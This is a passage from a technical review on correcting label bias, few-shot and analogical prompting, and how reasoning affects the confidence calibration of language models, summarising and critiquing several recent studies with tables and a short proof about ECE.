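In extreme cases, label bias makes a model give the same answer to almost every question. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B 1,000 logic questions to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", with no examples in the prompt. They scored each answer by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, and "unknown" scored highest on 999 questions. The three answers were correct equally often, so accuracy was 33.3%.

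However, the model had processed the questions. Yan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and it gave the right answer to 83% of the same questions. But a probe learns from labelled data, so its success does not show that the model's own scores contain the answer.

To test the scores themselves, they added a fixed number, or offset, to each label's score. They chose the offsets on a separate set of unlabelled questions, trying many combinations and keeping the one that made the model use each label about a third of the time. One question whose correct answer was "true" came out like this:

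| | "True" | "Unknown" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before correction | −5.89 | −3.49 | −6.18 |
| Offset added | +3.25 | 0 | +1.55 |
| Score after correction | −2.64 | −3.49 | −4.63 |

Contextual calibration has the same form, since dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logarithm. Yan and colleagues estimated the constants from real inputs and an assumed share for each label, whereas Zhao and colleagues used an empty input.

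The offsets raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on the 1,000 questions to 60.2%, about halfway to the probe's score. On ProofWriter, which puts similar logic into everyday language, they raised the model's accuracy from 33.4% to 67.8%, correcting 474 wrong answers but making 130 right answers wrong. As few as 25 unlabelled questions were enough to choose useful offsets.

Spreading the answers evenly over three labels would not by itself raise accuracy, because randomly assigned labels would be right only a third of the time. To check this, Yan and colleagues shuffled the corrected labels among the questions. On the ProofWriter questions that a simple word-counting classifier got wrong, Qwen3.5-9B's corrected labels were 31 points more accurate before shuffling than after, so the original scores must have contained information about individual questions.

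The abstract reports gains of 9 to 34 points for Qwen3.5 models, but that range excludes some weaker results. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, gained only 4.8 points. Qwen3.5-9B gained nothing on ANLI, a test of whether one text supports another, where its scores had not collapsed in the first place. Two older Pythia models did not benefit reliably.

A more serious limit is that every test set had equal numbers of each label, so the assumed label shares were correct by design. If a safety filter received 950 safe messages and 50 unsafe ones, offsets chosen for an even split would make it flag about 500 messages, at least 450 of them safe. The method therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how common each label is. With that estimate, the method might also correct small models that call nearly every tweet sarcastic, as two did in *TextReasoningBench*.

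### What examples do to confidence

Dhar and colleagues measured calibration for few-shot prompts in which the label follows the text directly. More examples usually raised accuracy but improved ECE only mildly on average. On When2Call, a test of whether a model should call an outside tool, adding examples worsened ECE and left accuracy about the same. Similar examples gave better calibration than random ones on average, but most of the models were still clearly miscalibrated.

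The examples can also be used to check a model's predictions, because their correct labels are known. Before the model reads an example's label, one can record which label it would predict and with what confidence. Ten examples provide ten predictions to check, with no extra labelled data.

A simple way to use the labelled examples is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by the single number that best fits its predictions on those examples. A number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Dhar and colleagues propose CalibFormer, a small neural network that processes these predictions in order and estimates the chance that the model's next answer is right. For each example, its input is the probabilities of the two most likely labels and how well the model did on the previous example. The input doesn't include the text, so the same network can work on new tasks.

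CalibFormer was trained on the outputs of three models over ten tasks and tested on other models and tasks, including toxicity, intent and medical questions. The table gives average ECE in percentage points, using a smoothed version of the measure and the better of two kinds of temperature scaling. The averages cover four tasks for Gemini and eight for the other models.

| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | CalibFormer |
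|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Similar | 18.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Random | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Similar | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

CalibFormer has the lowest average in every row, but temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-4-E4B. The worst result without correction was Phi-4-mini's ECE of 46.5 with random examples on WildGuard, a set of safe and harmful prompts. Temperature scaling reduced it to 8.1, and CalibFormer reduced it to 9.3. When a model is already well calibrated, correction can make its calibration slightly worse, as happened to Qwen3.5-9B on one set of product reviews.

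Correcting label bias did not fix overconfidence. Dhar and colleagues tested a method that estimates the bias from the examples instead of an empty text, and it raised Phi-4-mini's average ECE from 25.7 to 27.8. Such a method moves probability from one label to another, and the resulting probabilities can be just as extreme as before. Averaging the model's predictions over five different orders of the examples, which reduces the recency effect, lowered ECE only to 21.4.

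### Examples that include reasoning

Plain examples need only a label, but chain-of-thought examples also need sound reasoning. Proboszcz and Cichosz left these out because correct reasoning about these abstracts is hard to write. They tested a chain-of-thought prompt without examples, which gave an MCC of 0.188, compared with 0.163 for their best prompt with three plain examples. The chain of thought probably does not explain this difference, because direct answers to a very similar prompt, in the same output format and also without examples, scored 0.199.

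*Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis* comes closer to a direct comparison. For its larger models, reasoning helped less as the number of examples in the prompt grew, so adding a few more plain examples may be easier than writing out reasoning for each one. On the abstract patterns in *The Curse of CoT*, extra examples even increased the advantage of direct answering over reasoning.

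## Does asking the model for analogous cases help?

Asking a model to recall similar cases raised accuracy in the first tests, most of which involved mathematics or programming. In a larger recent comparison on multiple-choice questions, it did no better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and gave no measurable benefit to models with built-in reasoning. For classification, there is better evidence for showing the model real labelled examples similar to the case being classified. No one seems to have measured how analogical prompting affects calibration.

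### What the prompt asks for

Yasunaga and colleagues used one instruction to ask the model both to recall analogous cases and to solve the original problem. Having the model write each case in a separate call worked about as well, so they kept the single instruction for convenience.

The prompt must ask for cases that differ, because some models otherwise write the same problem several times. Three to five cases worked best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 34.8% with one case and 37.3% with three. Yasunaga and colleagues think the model relied too heavily on the case when it had only one.

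In a variant for harder tasks, the model first names the core concepts and writes a short tutorial on them. GPT-4 solved 19% of Codeforces programming problems on the first attempt with this variant, compared with 17% with cases alone and 16% with an ordinary chain of thought. The tutorial worked better before the cases than after them because the model then recalled problems with the same underlying method, not just similar wording. A classification prompt could ask for a definition of each label before the cases, but the tutorial's gains were smaller on simpler tasks.

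### Results on questions with a fixed set of answers

The results closest to classification come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests. In four of the five tasks that Yasunaga and colleagues used, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. (The fifth is sorting words.) These are GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracies:

| Task | Question alone (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Chain of thought with three worked examples (%) | Analogical prompting (%) |
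|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 30.0 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |
| Temporal sequences | 40.4 | 44.8 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Coloured objects | 50.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 68.0 |
| Formal fallacies | 53.6 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| Average | 43.6 | 49.3 | 53.0 | 56.5 |

Analogical prompting beat a plain chain of thought by 7.2 points on average and human-written worked examples by 3.5. On the mathematics sets, it beat a plain chain of thought by only two to three points.

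The fallacy task is the most like text classification, because the model labels an argument valid or invalid. It also had the smallest gain, which did not replicate. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) ran the same task with a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo, and analogical prompting scored 51.2%, barely better than guessing.

In a broader and more recent test, *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) ran eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. The options change with every question, so this is still not text classification, but they tested each technique on the same questions and models.

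Eight models without built-in reasoning averaged 48.3% with direct answering, 52.7% with a chain of thought and 53.0% with analogical prompting. The last two scores do not differ significantly, so the gain over direct answering seems to come from reasoning of any kind before the answer. Four models with built-in reasoning, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, averaged 70.8%, 70.7% and 70.5% on the same three prompts, with no significant differences.

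The analogical prompt may have been at a disadvantage because its template used wording meant for mathematics in all ten subjects. The model also answers each recalled case in the same format as the real question, and Preet and colleagues found that scoring the first answer instead of the last changed measured accuracy by more than 30 points. A classification program that uses this prompt therefore needs to read the last label.

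### Do the cases have to be relevant, or correct?

If analogous cases help because they resemble the problem, relevant cases should help more than irrelevant ones. Qin and colleagues tested this by changing a few words of the prompt so that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote other kinds of cases before answering. They ran each version three times, using samples of 500 problems for the mathematics sets and all the questions for BIG-Bench.

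| Cases the model had to write | Four BIG-Bench tasks (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 59.8 | 71.5 | 33.3 |
| "Not applicable" to the question | 57.9 | 75.5 | 36.1 |
| Random, same type of task | 57.0 | 75.1 | 36.3 |
| Random, different type of task | 53.2 | 76.3 | 34.1 |
| Random, about biology | 58.4 | 75.3 | 34.6 |

The BIG-Bench column averages the four tasks with fixed answers. Relevant cases scored highest on this average, but biology cases came within 1.4 points. On mathematics, every kind of irrelevant case scored higher than the relevant ones. The model had followed the instruction, since its "relevant" problems were much closer in meaning to the question than the others. Qin and colleagues did not test a prompt without cases, so these figures do not show how much any kind of case helped.

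The researchers suspected that relevant problems are harder, so the model makes more mistakes when solving them. A check of 50 model-written MATH cases of each kind supported this, with correct solutions in 62% of the relevant cases and 86% of the random ones. The researchers then moved the cases from the model's output into the prompt so that they could change the answers. When they used GPT-4's answers, which were mostly right, accuracy on MATH rose from 37.0% to 44.4% with relevant cases, but only from 39.2% to 40.0% with random mathematics problems.

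Qin and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the recalled cases matters and their relevance does not. Their MATH results support only the claim about correctness. Once the answers to the cases were mostly right, relevant cases did better than random ones by more than four points, so relevance seems to help when the model can also solve the cases it recalls. On GSM8K, relevant and random cases ended up about equal.

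Even the correctness of the cases explains only part of the results. On MATH, replacing the answers in relevant cases with random numbers lowered accuracy only from 37.0% to 36.0%. Yasunaga and colleagues had also inspected 50 of their own successes and 50 failures by hand. The recalled cases were both relevant and correct in 35 of the successes and 28 of the failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of those failures happened because the model followed a case too closely, and others because the new problem was harder than the cases.

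Reusing one set of cases takes less computation than generating new ones for each question. Qin and colleagues had the model write a few random problems once, checked them by hand, and put the same set in every prompt. Accuracy averaged 56.3% over the two mathematics sets, compared with 52.4% when the model wrote relevant cases each time. This is in effect few-shot prompting with examples written by the model.

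All the tests of correctness used mathematics, where a solution is objectively right or wrong, so their results may not carry over to classification labels. Min and colleagues found that wrong labels did surprisingly little harm in few-shot classification, though they used older models and examples without reasoning.

### When one instruction asks for too much

*Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ramji and Ramji, 2024) applied analogical prompting to linguistic puzzles. The model sees a few sentences in a rare language with their English translations and has to translate a new one. Given a puzzle in Montenegrin, for example, it might identify the language as Slavic and write similar puzzles in Croatian.

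The first version used a single prompt, which asked the model to write three puzzles translating into English and three translating out of it, in various languages of the same family, and then solve the original puzzle. In the two-stage version, one call produced the extra puzzles and a second call received them along with the original examples.

| Model | Best result without analogies (%) | One instruction (%) | Two stages (%) |
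|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 38.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 65.8 | 22.4 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.2 | 3.3 | 20.1 |

Ramji and Ramji attribute the drop to an overloaded instruction. This is plausible, since the prompt asked for much more than that of Yasunaga and colleagues, whose single instruction worked as well as separate calls. Cut-off output may also have contributed. In an ordinary chain-of-thought test on these puzzles, Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy rose from 37.9% with a limit of 512 tokens to 65.8% with a limit of 4,096.

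Splitting the task also lets one model write the cases and another use them. Llama-3.1-405B reached 71.7% with GPT-4o's puzzles and 71.3% with puzzles from Aya-23-35B, a much weaker multilingual model. The small Llama model gained nothing even from GPT-4o's puzzles.

Some of the recalled cases were invented. For Kalam, a language of New Guinea, Aya made up three languages called X, Y and Z. Nobody could check most of the cases, because so few people know the languages. If such cases still help a strong model, correctness can't be all that matters, and they may help partly by showing the model what form a solution takes. They might help a classifier in the same way, but translation puzzles are weak evidence for that.

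### Self-written cases and labelled neighbours

Someone who wants similar cases for classification usually has labelled data to search. Annotators labelled those examples, whereas the model labels the cases it recalls. Suppose the annotators of a sarcasm dataset don't count friendly teasing as sarcastic, but the model does. If asked for cases similar to a teasing remark, the model will probably recall other teasing and label it "sarcastic". A similar remark retrieved from the dataset would be labelled "not sarcastic", which would show the model the annotators' rule.

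Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, tested retrieval on five sets of film reviews and news stories, using text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Their method, CARP (clue and reasoning prompting), has the model list clues such as keywords and tone, reason from them, and then choose a label. They put 16 examples in the prompt and chose them in three ways: at random, by general similarity of meaning, or by similarity according to RoBERTa, a smaller model that they had trained on the same labels. These are average accuracies, recalculated from the five datasets because two of the printed averages are wrong:

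| Examples in the prompt | Direct answering (%) | Chain of thought (%) | CARP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| Random | 91.3 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Similar in general meaning | 92.8 | 93.4 | 95.2 |
| Similar according to trained RoBERTa | 94.1 | 94.4 | 96.0 |

Better neighbours helped direct answering most, by 2.8 points over random examples, and CARP least. The model generated the reasoning in the CARP examples, producing clues and an explanation to match each training text and its correct label. CARP therefore still uses human labels but spares people the laborious task of writing the reasoning.

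These gains need a lot of labelled data. With only 16 labelled texts per class to search, CARP averaged 89.6%, which is below its score with no examples. It needed about 256 per class to match that score. RoBERTa alone, trained on the full data, averaged 95.4%, more than the language model achieved using neighbours found by RoBERTa with either direct answering or a plain chain of thought. Similarly, a random forest beat the best language model on medical abstracts.

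Sun and colleagues did not test self-written cases. Yasunaga and colleagues compared self-written cases with retrieved ones, but on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. With text-davinci-003, accuracy was 61% with self-written cases and 57% with retrieved ones, while two weaker models did slightly better with retrieved cases. A strong model can solve mathematics problems that it makes up. I expect retrieval to do better on classification whenever the labels depend on conventions that the model has never seen, because it can't work those out itself.

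Material supplied by people helps some newer models more than others. In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (2025), a prompt with definitions and examples raised Claude 4.5 Opus's kappa from 0.48 to 0.58 but barely changed the kappa of GPT-5 and o3.

### The missing calibration experiment

Asking for analogous cases may make a model overconfident. A model that leans towards "sarcastic" may recall three sarcastic posts, and the majority effect would then push it further towards that label. The recalled cases would look like independent support, even though the initial leaning produced them.

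Results for related prompts are mixed. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that prompts that made the model write out knowledge or intermediate steps lowered ECE but increased overconfidence. Both can happen because ECE can fall while confidence in individual wrong answers rises. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023) reports that examples with the model's own explanations made it more confident than examples with human explanations, and may have improved its calibration. Neither result is about cases that the model invented and labeled itself.

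An experiment could build on *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025), which compares confidence with accuracy on fallacy classification, with and without extra queries about the text. Each model would label the same texts under five prompts: direct answering, ordinary chain of thought, recall of relevant cases, recall of random cases, and retrieved labelled examples similar to the text. The last three should contain the same number of cases. About 2,000 texts per dataset would be a sensible minimum, because with ten confidence bins of 200 texts, an accuracy of 80% in one bin has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

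The recalled cases should come from a separate call, so that the experimenter can save them and rerun them with labels corrected by annotators. Any change in calibration between the two runs would then come from the model's labelling errors. For each prompt, the experimenter would record token probability and verbalised confidence, and report ECE, overconfidence, AUROC and the Brier score.

Sample agreement needs to be measured both with the same recalled cases in every run and with new cases recalled each time. If ten runs agree on 95% of labels with fixed cases but only 70% with new ones, much of the apparent certainty depends on which cases the model recalled. Counting the labels of the recalled cases would also help show whether they inflate confidence. They do if confidence rises with the share of labels that match the final answer while accuracy stays flat. Asking for an equal number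 of cases from each class would then be an easy correction to try.

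## Does reasoning make a model's confidence more accurate?

Reasoning can make a model's confidence more or less accurate, depending largely on how the confidence is measured. Verbalised confidence is usually better calibrated in reasoning models than in ordinary ones, although both tend to be overconfident on hard questions. Token probability usually becomes less accurate after a chain of thought, while sample agreement becomes more accurate. Published results seem to conflict partly because researchers use "calibration" to mean different things. Most of the studies use question answering, so they are only indirect evidence about classification.

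### Verbalised confidence in reasoning models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, they compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contained short factual questions, and the other four contained multiple-choice exam questions. After each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

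The study gave both the ordinary models and the reasoning models the same instructions to reason towards an answer and then about their confidence in it. It therefore compares an ordinary chain of thought with the kind that reasoning models write, in which they try alternatives, check their work and backtrack.

In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning does little to help models answer them, so higher accuracy cannot explain most of the improvement:

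| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy (%) | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy (%) | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8 → 72.7 | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7 → 49.1 | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4 → 82.4 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0 → 57.0 | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5 → 68.7 | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1 → 45.2 | 0.302 → 0.288 |
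| Qwen3 non-thinking → Qwen3 thinking | 71.1 → 76.8 | 0.207 → 0.063 | 51.1 → 53.5 | 0.403 → 0.226 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 answered fewer questions correctly than GLM-4, but its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.721 compared with 0.643 for GLM-4.

Reasoning models also used more of the confidence scale. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers one of the top two confidence levels. R1-Distill-Qwen spread its answers more widely, though it rarely stated confidence below 55%. On harder material, even the reasoning models' confidence was far from reliable. Their AUROCs on the non-mathematical questions of SuperGPQA, one of the exam sets, were between 0.54 and 0.59, where 0.5 means that confidence does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

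The published figures for Qwen3 in thinking mode match those for QwQ, a different reasoning model, to the last decimal on all six question sets, so one of the two rows in the table is probably a copying error. This matters because Qwen3 is the only model in the study that is compared using the same parameters, with thinking mode on and off. The other pairs differ in training as well as in the reasoning they write.

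Yoon and colleagues tested whether the reasoning itself improved calibration. They stopped the models at various points in the chain of reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence level. In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles instead, and rose again when it rejected him. Calibration improved steadily along the chain in reasoning models but not in ordinary ones. When they removed the exploring and backtracking from the chains, calibration got significantly worse. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, which suggests that special training isn't essential.

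### More reasoning from the same model

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. In their abstract, they describe reasoning models as typically overconfident, and more so when they reason for longer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, also using verbalised confidence. On the three harder sets, the models' confidence was typically above 85%.

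This is consistent with the results of Yoon and colleagues. Reasoning models can be overconfident but less so than ordinary models, which Mei and colleagues did not test.

To measure the effect of longer reasoning, they ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high levels. From low to high, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2. These figures cover only the questions that the models answered wrongly at every level. Accuracy on those questions is zero in every bin, so the formula for ECE becomes

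$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| 0 - \text{conf}(B_m) \right| = \text{mean confidence}$$

In other words, the models became 7 and 2 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that their calibration got worse. A model that gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 of them right is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE on the 20 wrong answers alone is 0.8. Confidence in the right answers may also have risen, in which case the models may have separated right answers from wrong ones as well as before.

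Over all the questions, deeper reasoning on average improved both accuracy and calibration. The effect depended on the question set:

- **GPQA (graduate-level science):** Accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high reasoning, and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- **StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps):** Accuracy was already fairly high, and neither measure changed much.
- **SimpleQA (short factual questions):** Accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose much more.

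SimpleQA is the best evidence for the warning in the abstract. If a model hasn't learned a fact, more reasoning is unlikely to supply it but may still lead the model to settle on a guess. The same could happen in classification when the right label depends on a convention the model was never exposed to.

Mei and colleagues also asked a fresh copy of each model to look for flaws in the first chain of reasoning and then state its confidence in the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. Telling the models to think step by step had little effect on accuracy or calibration, probably because they were already doing so.

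### A study of experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, used a task much closer to text classification. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) mark many statements with the experts' level of confidence, such as "high confidence". The researchers removed the marks from 300 statements and asked models to choose between "low", "medium", "high" and "very high".

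One experiment varied the reasoning budget of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, then fell to 35.7% with 768. It returned to 41.7% with the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. The early gain could easily be chance, since an accuracy of 42% on 300 statements has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4% on a larger set, in which the model judged how strong the evidence is that each of 1,053 substances and other exposures causes cancer.

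The study measures calibration by the average label, counting "low" as 0 and "very high" as 3. Without reasoning, the model's average on the climate statements was about 6% too high. With a reasoning budget of 384 tokens, it was 21.3% too high. On the cancer set, the average was 15.6% too high without reasoning and 35.6% too high with a budget of 320 tokens.

These figures describe how confident the model thinks the experts are, not how confident it is in its own labels, and Lacombe and colleagues report no ECE. In effect, reasoning shifted the model's label bias toward higher labels. That matters to anyone who uses a model to grade the strength of evidence, but it doesn't show whether reasoning makes a model's own confidence less accurate.

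Letting a model search the web had a much larger effect, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information may matter more than the amount of reasoning. But the IPCC reports are public and print the confidence label straight after each statement, so the model could have found the answers by searching. The researchers did not test for this, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the model could judge new statements with no published label.

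### Why ECE cannot be smaller than the overall gap

ECE depends partly on accuracy, and a short proof makes the connection clear. Let $w_m$ be the share of answers in bin $m$, $a_m$ their accuracy and $c_m$ their mean confidence. Let $A$ and $C$ be the accuracy and mean confidence over all the answers. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m |a_m - c_m| \;\geq\; \left| \sum_m w_m (a_m - c_m) \right| = |A - C|$$

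The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel if they are added before taking the absolute value. The last step holds because the weighted averages of $a_m$ and $c_m$ over the bins are $A$ and $C$. So ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The two are equal when no bins err in opposite directions, for example when a model is overconfident in every bin.

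A model can improve its ECE without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it always states a confidence of 0.9. If it is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.3. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 80%, its ECE falls to 0.1, even though its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers.

The models that Mei and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this. Gemini's ECE fell almost linearly as its accuracy rose across question sets, with a correlation of −1. Claude's correlation was −0.69, so its confidence seems to have varied more with the difficulty of the questions. This also makes the results on factual questions from Yoon and colleagues valuable, because ECE fell there even when accuracy fell.

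### A reported ECE that is too small

The bound also helps check published results. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that a model may become overconfident when it reasons beyond a certain point, because it commits to an early guess and then keeps finding support for it. They wrote 47 trick questions on topics such as counting and spatial reasoning, and asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer them with no, light, medium or heavy reasoning and then state its confidence.

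| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

With heavy reasoning, mean confidence was about 0.984 and accuracy was 0.739. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between them, so it must be at least 0.245, and the reported value of 0.015 is impossible if all these figures describe the same answers. The text also gives the gap as above 0.25 at every level, which makes the conflict slightly worse. The ECEs in the other three rows are also smaller than the gaps, as is the ECE for the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which is 0.035 with a gap of 0.155.

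Averaging over the three runs cannot explain this, because the bound holds in each run and therefore also for the averages. Either some of the figures are wrong or the ECE and the gap were calculated from different sets of answers.

If the gaps are correct, they count against the paper's main claim. Between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, accuracy rose by 28 points while mean confidence rose by only about 3, from 0.954 to 0.984, so overconfidence halved.

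The study would be weak evidence even without this problem. Only 42% of replies contained a usable answer and confidence figure. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to hedge in words instead of giving a figure when it is uncertain, which would leave a sample of unusually confident replies. They tested the 70B model only without reasoning, so the results on the amount of reasoning come from a single small model.

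### Reasoning and chat models on six question sets

Michael and colleagues compared five reasoning models with six chat models, using verbalised confidence. These are the averages for each group, with every model counted equally:

| Question set | Reasoning models: accuracy (%) | Chat models: accuracy (%) | Reasoning models: ECE | Chat models: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (true or false) | 84.6 | 79.8 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
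| SciQ (science trivia) | 97.5 | 95.2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 97.5 | 91.8 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75.1 | 44.8 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval (judging given answers) | 52.1 (fixed) | 52.1 (fixed) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| LifeEval (life expectancy) | 54.2 | 52.8 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The reasoning models had a lower average ECE on every set, but the difference was large only on LSAT-AR and LifeEval.

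On the logic puzzles, ECE mostly followed accuracy. The four models that got more than 95% right had an average ECE of about 0.06, while the other seven averaged 0.44. The split between reasoning and chat models isn't clean. The reasoning group includes Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, which got fewer than half the puzzles right and had ECEs of 0.39 and 0.33. Michael and colleagues do not say whether Claude's thinking mode was on. The chat group includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason by default and got 96.5% right, with an ECE of 0.04.

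LifeEval is a better test because accuracy was nearly equal. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, estimates when the person will die, and states the chance that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare that chance with official US life tables. However, some reasoning models may have memorized the tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in fewer than 1% from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

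Memory doesn't explain the whole difference. Among answers with no sign of it, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037 (692 questions), compared with 0.084 for GPT-4o (706) and 0.130 for DeepSeek-V3 (709). But Claude's thinking mode may have been off, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from built-in reasoning.

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a cleaner comparison because they share a base model. R1 had the lower ECE on five of the six sets, and V3 was slightly better on BoolQ. On science trivia and reading comprehension, both models were underconfident, and R1 was better calibrated because it stated higher confidence. On reading comprehension, V3 was right 95% of the time but stated an average confidence of 73%, while R1 was right 94% of the time and stated 87%.

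The same pattern caused o3's worst results. On reading comprehension, it was right 98% of the time but its average confidence was 76%, for an ECE of 0.22. Michael and colleagues found that models, like people, were generally too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. Whether a reasoning model looks overconfident therefore depends partly on how hard the questions are, which helps explain the worse results from the hard question sets that Mei and colleagues used.

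### Three confidence readings from the same models

All the results so far for a model's confidence in its own answers use verbalised confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared it with other measures of confidence in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested four models on four datasets, running each of the sixteen model-dataset pairs with and without a prompted chain of thought. Three of the datasets ask questions about images. The fourth, Oxford-IIIT Pet, is a pure classification task in which the model names the breed of a cat or dog.

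For sample agreement, they ran each model ten times. They also asked each model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" as its self-reported confidence. This differs from the verbalised confidence in the other studies, where the model states a figure or picks a level. The table averages ECE over the sixteen pairs:

| Confidence reading | ECE with direct answering | ECE with chain of thought | Pairs in which reasoning lowered ECE |
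|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.245 | 0.322 | 3 of 16 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.341 | 0.327 | 10 of 16 |
| Sample agreement | 0.337 | 0.236 | 16 of 16 |

For the same models and questions, reasoning appears to damage calibration when confidence is measured by token probability, but to improve it when confidence is measured by sample agreement.

The effect of reasoning on self-reported confidence varied with the task. Confidence became more accurate in all eight model-dataset pairs on the two datasets that require the most reasoning, one on mathematics and one on expert knowledge. It became less accurate in all four models on OK-VQA, which tests general knowledge about pictures and where reasoning also led to fewer correct answers.

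On average, sample agreement with reasoning was only slightly better calibrated than token probability with direct answering, and it requires ten chains of thought instead of one short answer. The extra computation is easier to justify when reasoning also makes the answers more accurate.

### One chain commits, several can disagree

Token probability after a chain of thought reflects only the one chain the model wrote, which usually reaches a conclusion before the answer. If the model has written that the cat's markings show it is a Birman, "Birman" is easy to predict after "the breed is", whether or not the cat is one. The high probability shows that the answer agrees with the text before it. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning.

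In one example, a model misread a length as 3 inches instead of 2, both with and without reasoning. But as its reasoning converged on the wrong answer, the probability it gave "3" rose above what it gave when answering directly.

They tested the explanation by hiding the answer wherever it appeared in the reasoning and measuring the answer's token probability again. The test used one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and 3,900 OK-VQA questions. They measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks how quickly errors disappear as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

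| Text before the answer | PRR of token probability |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
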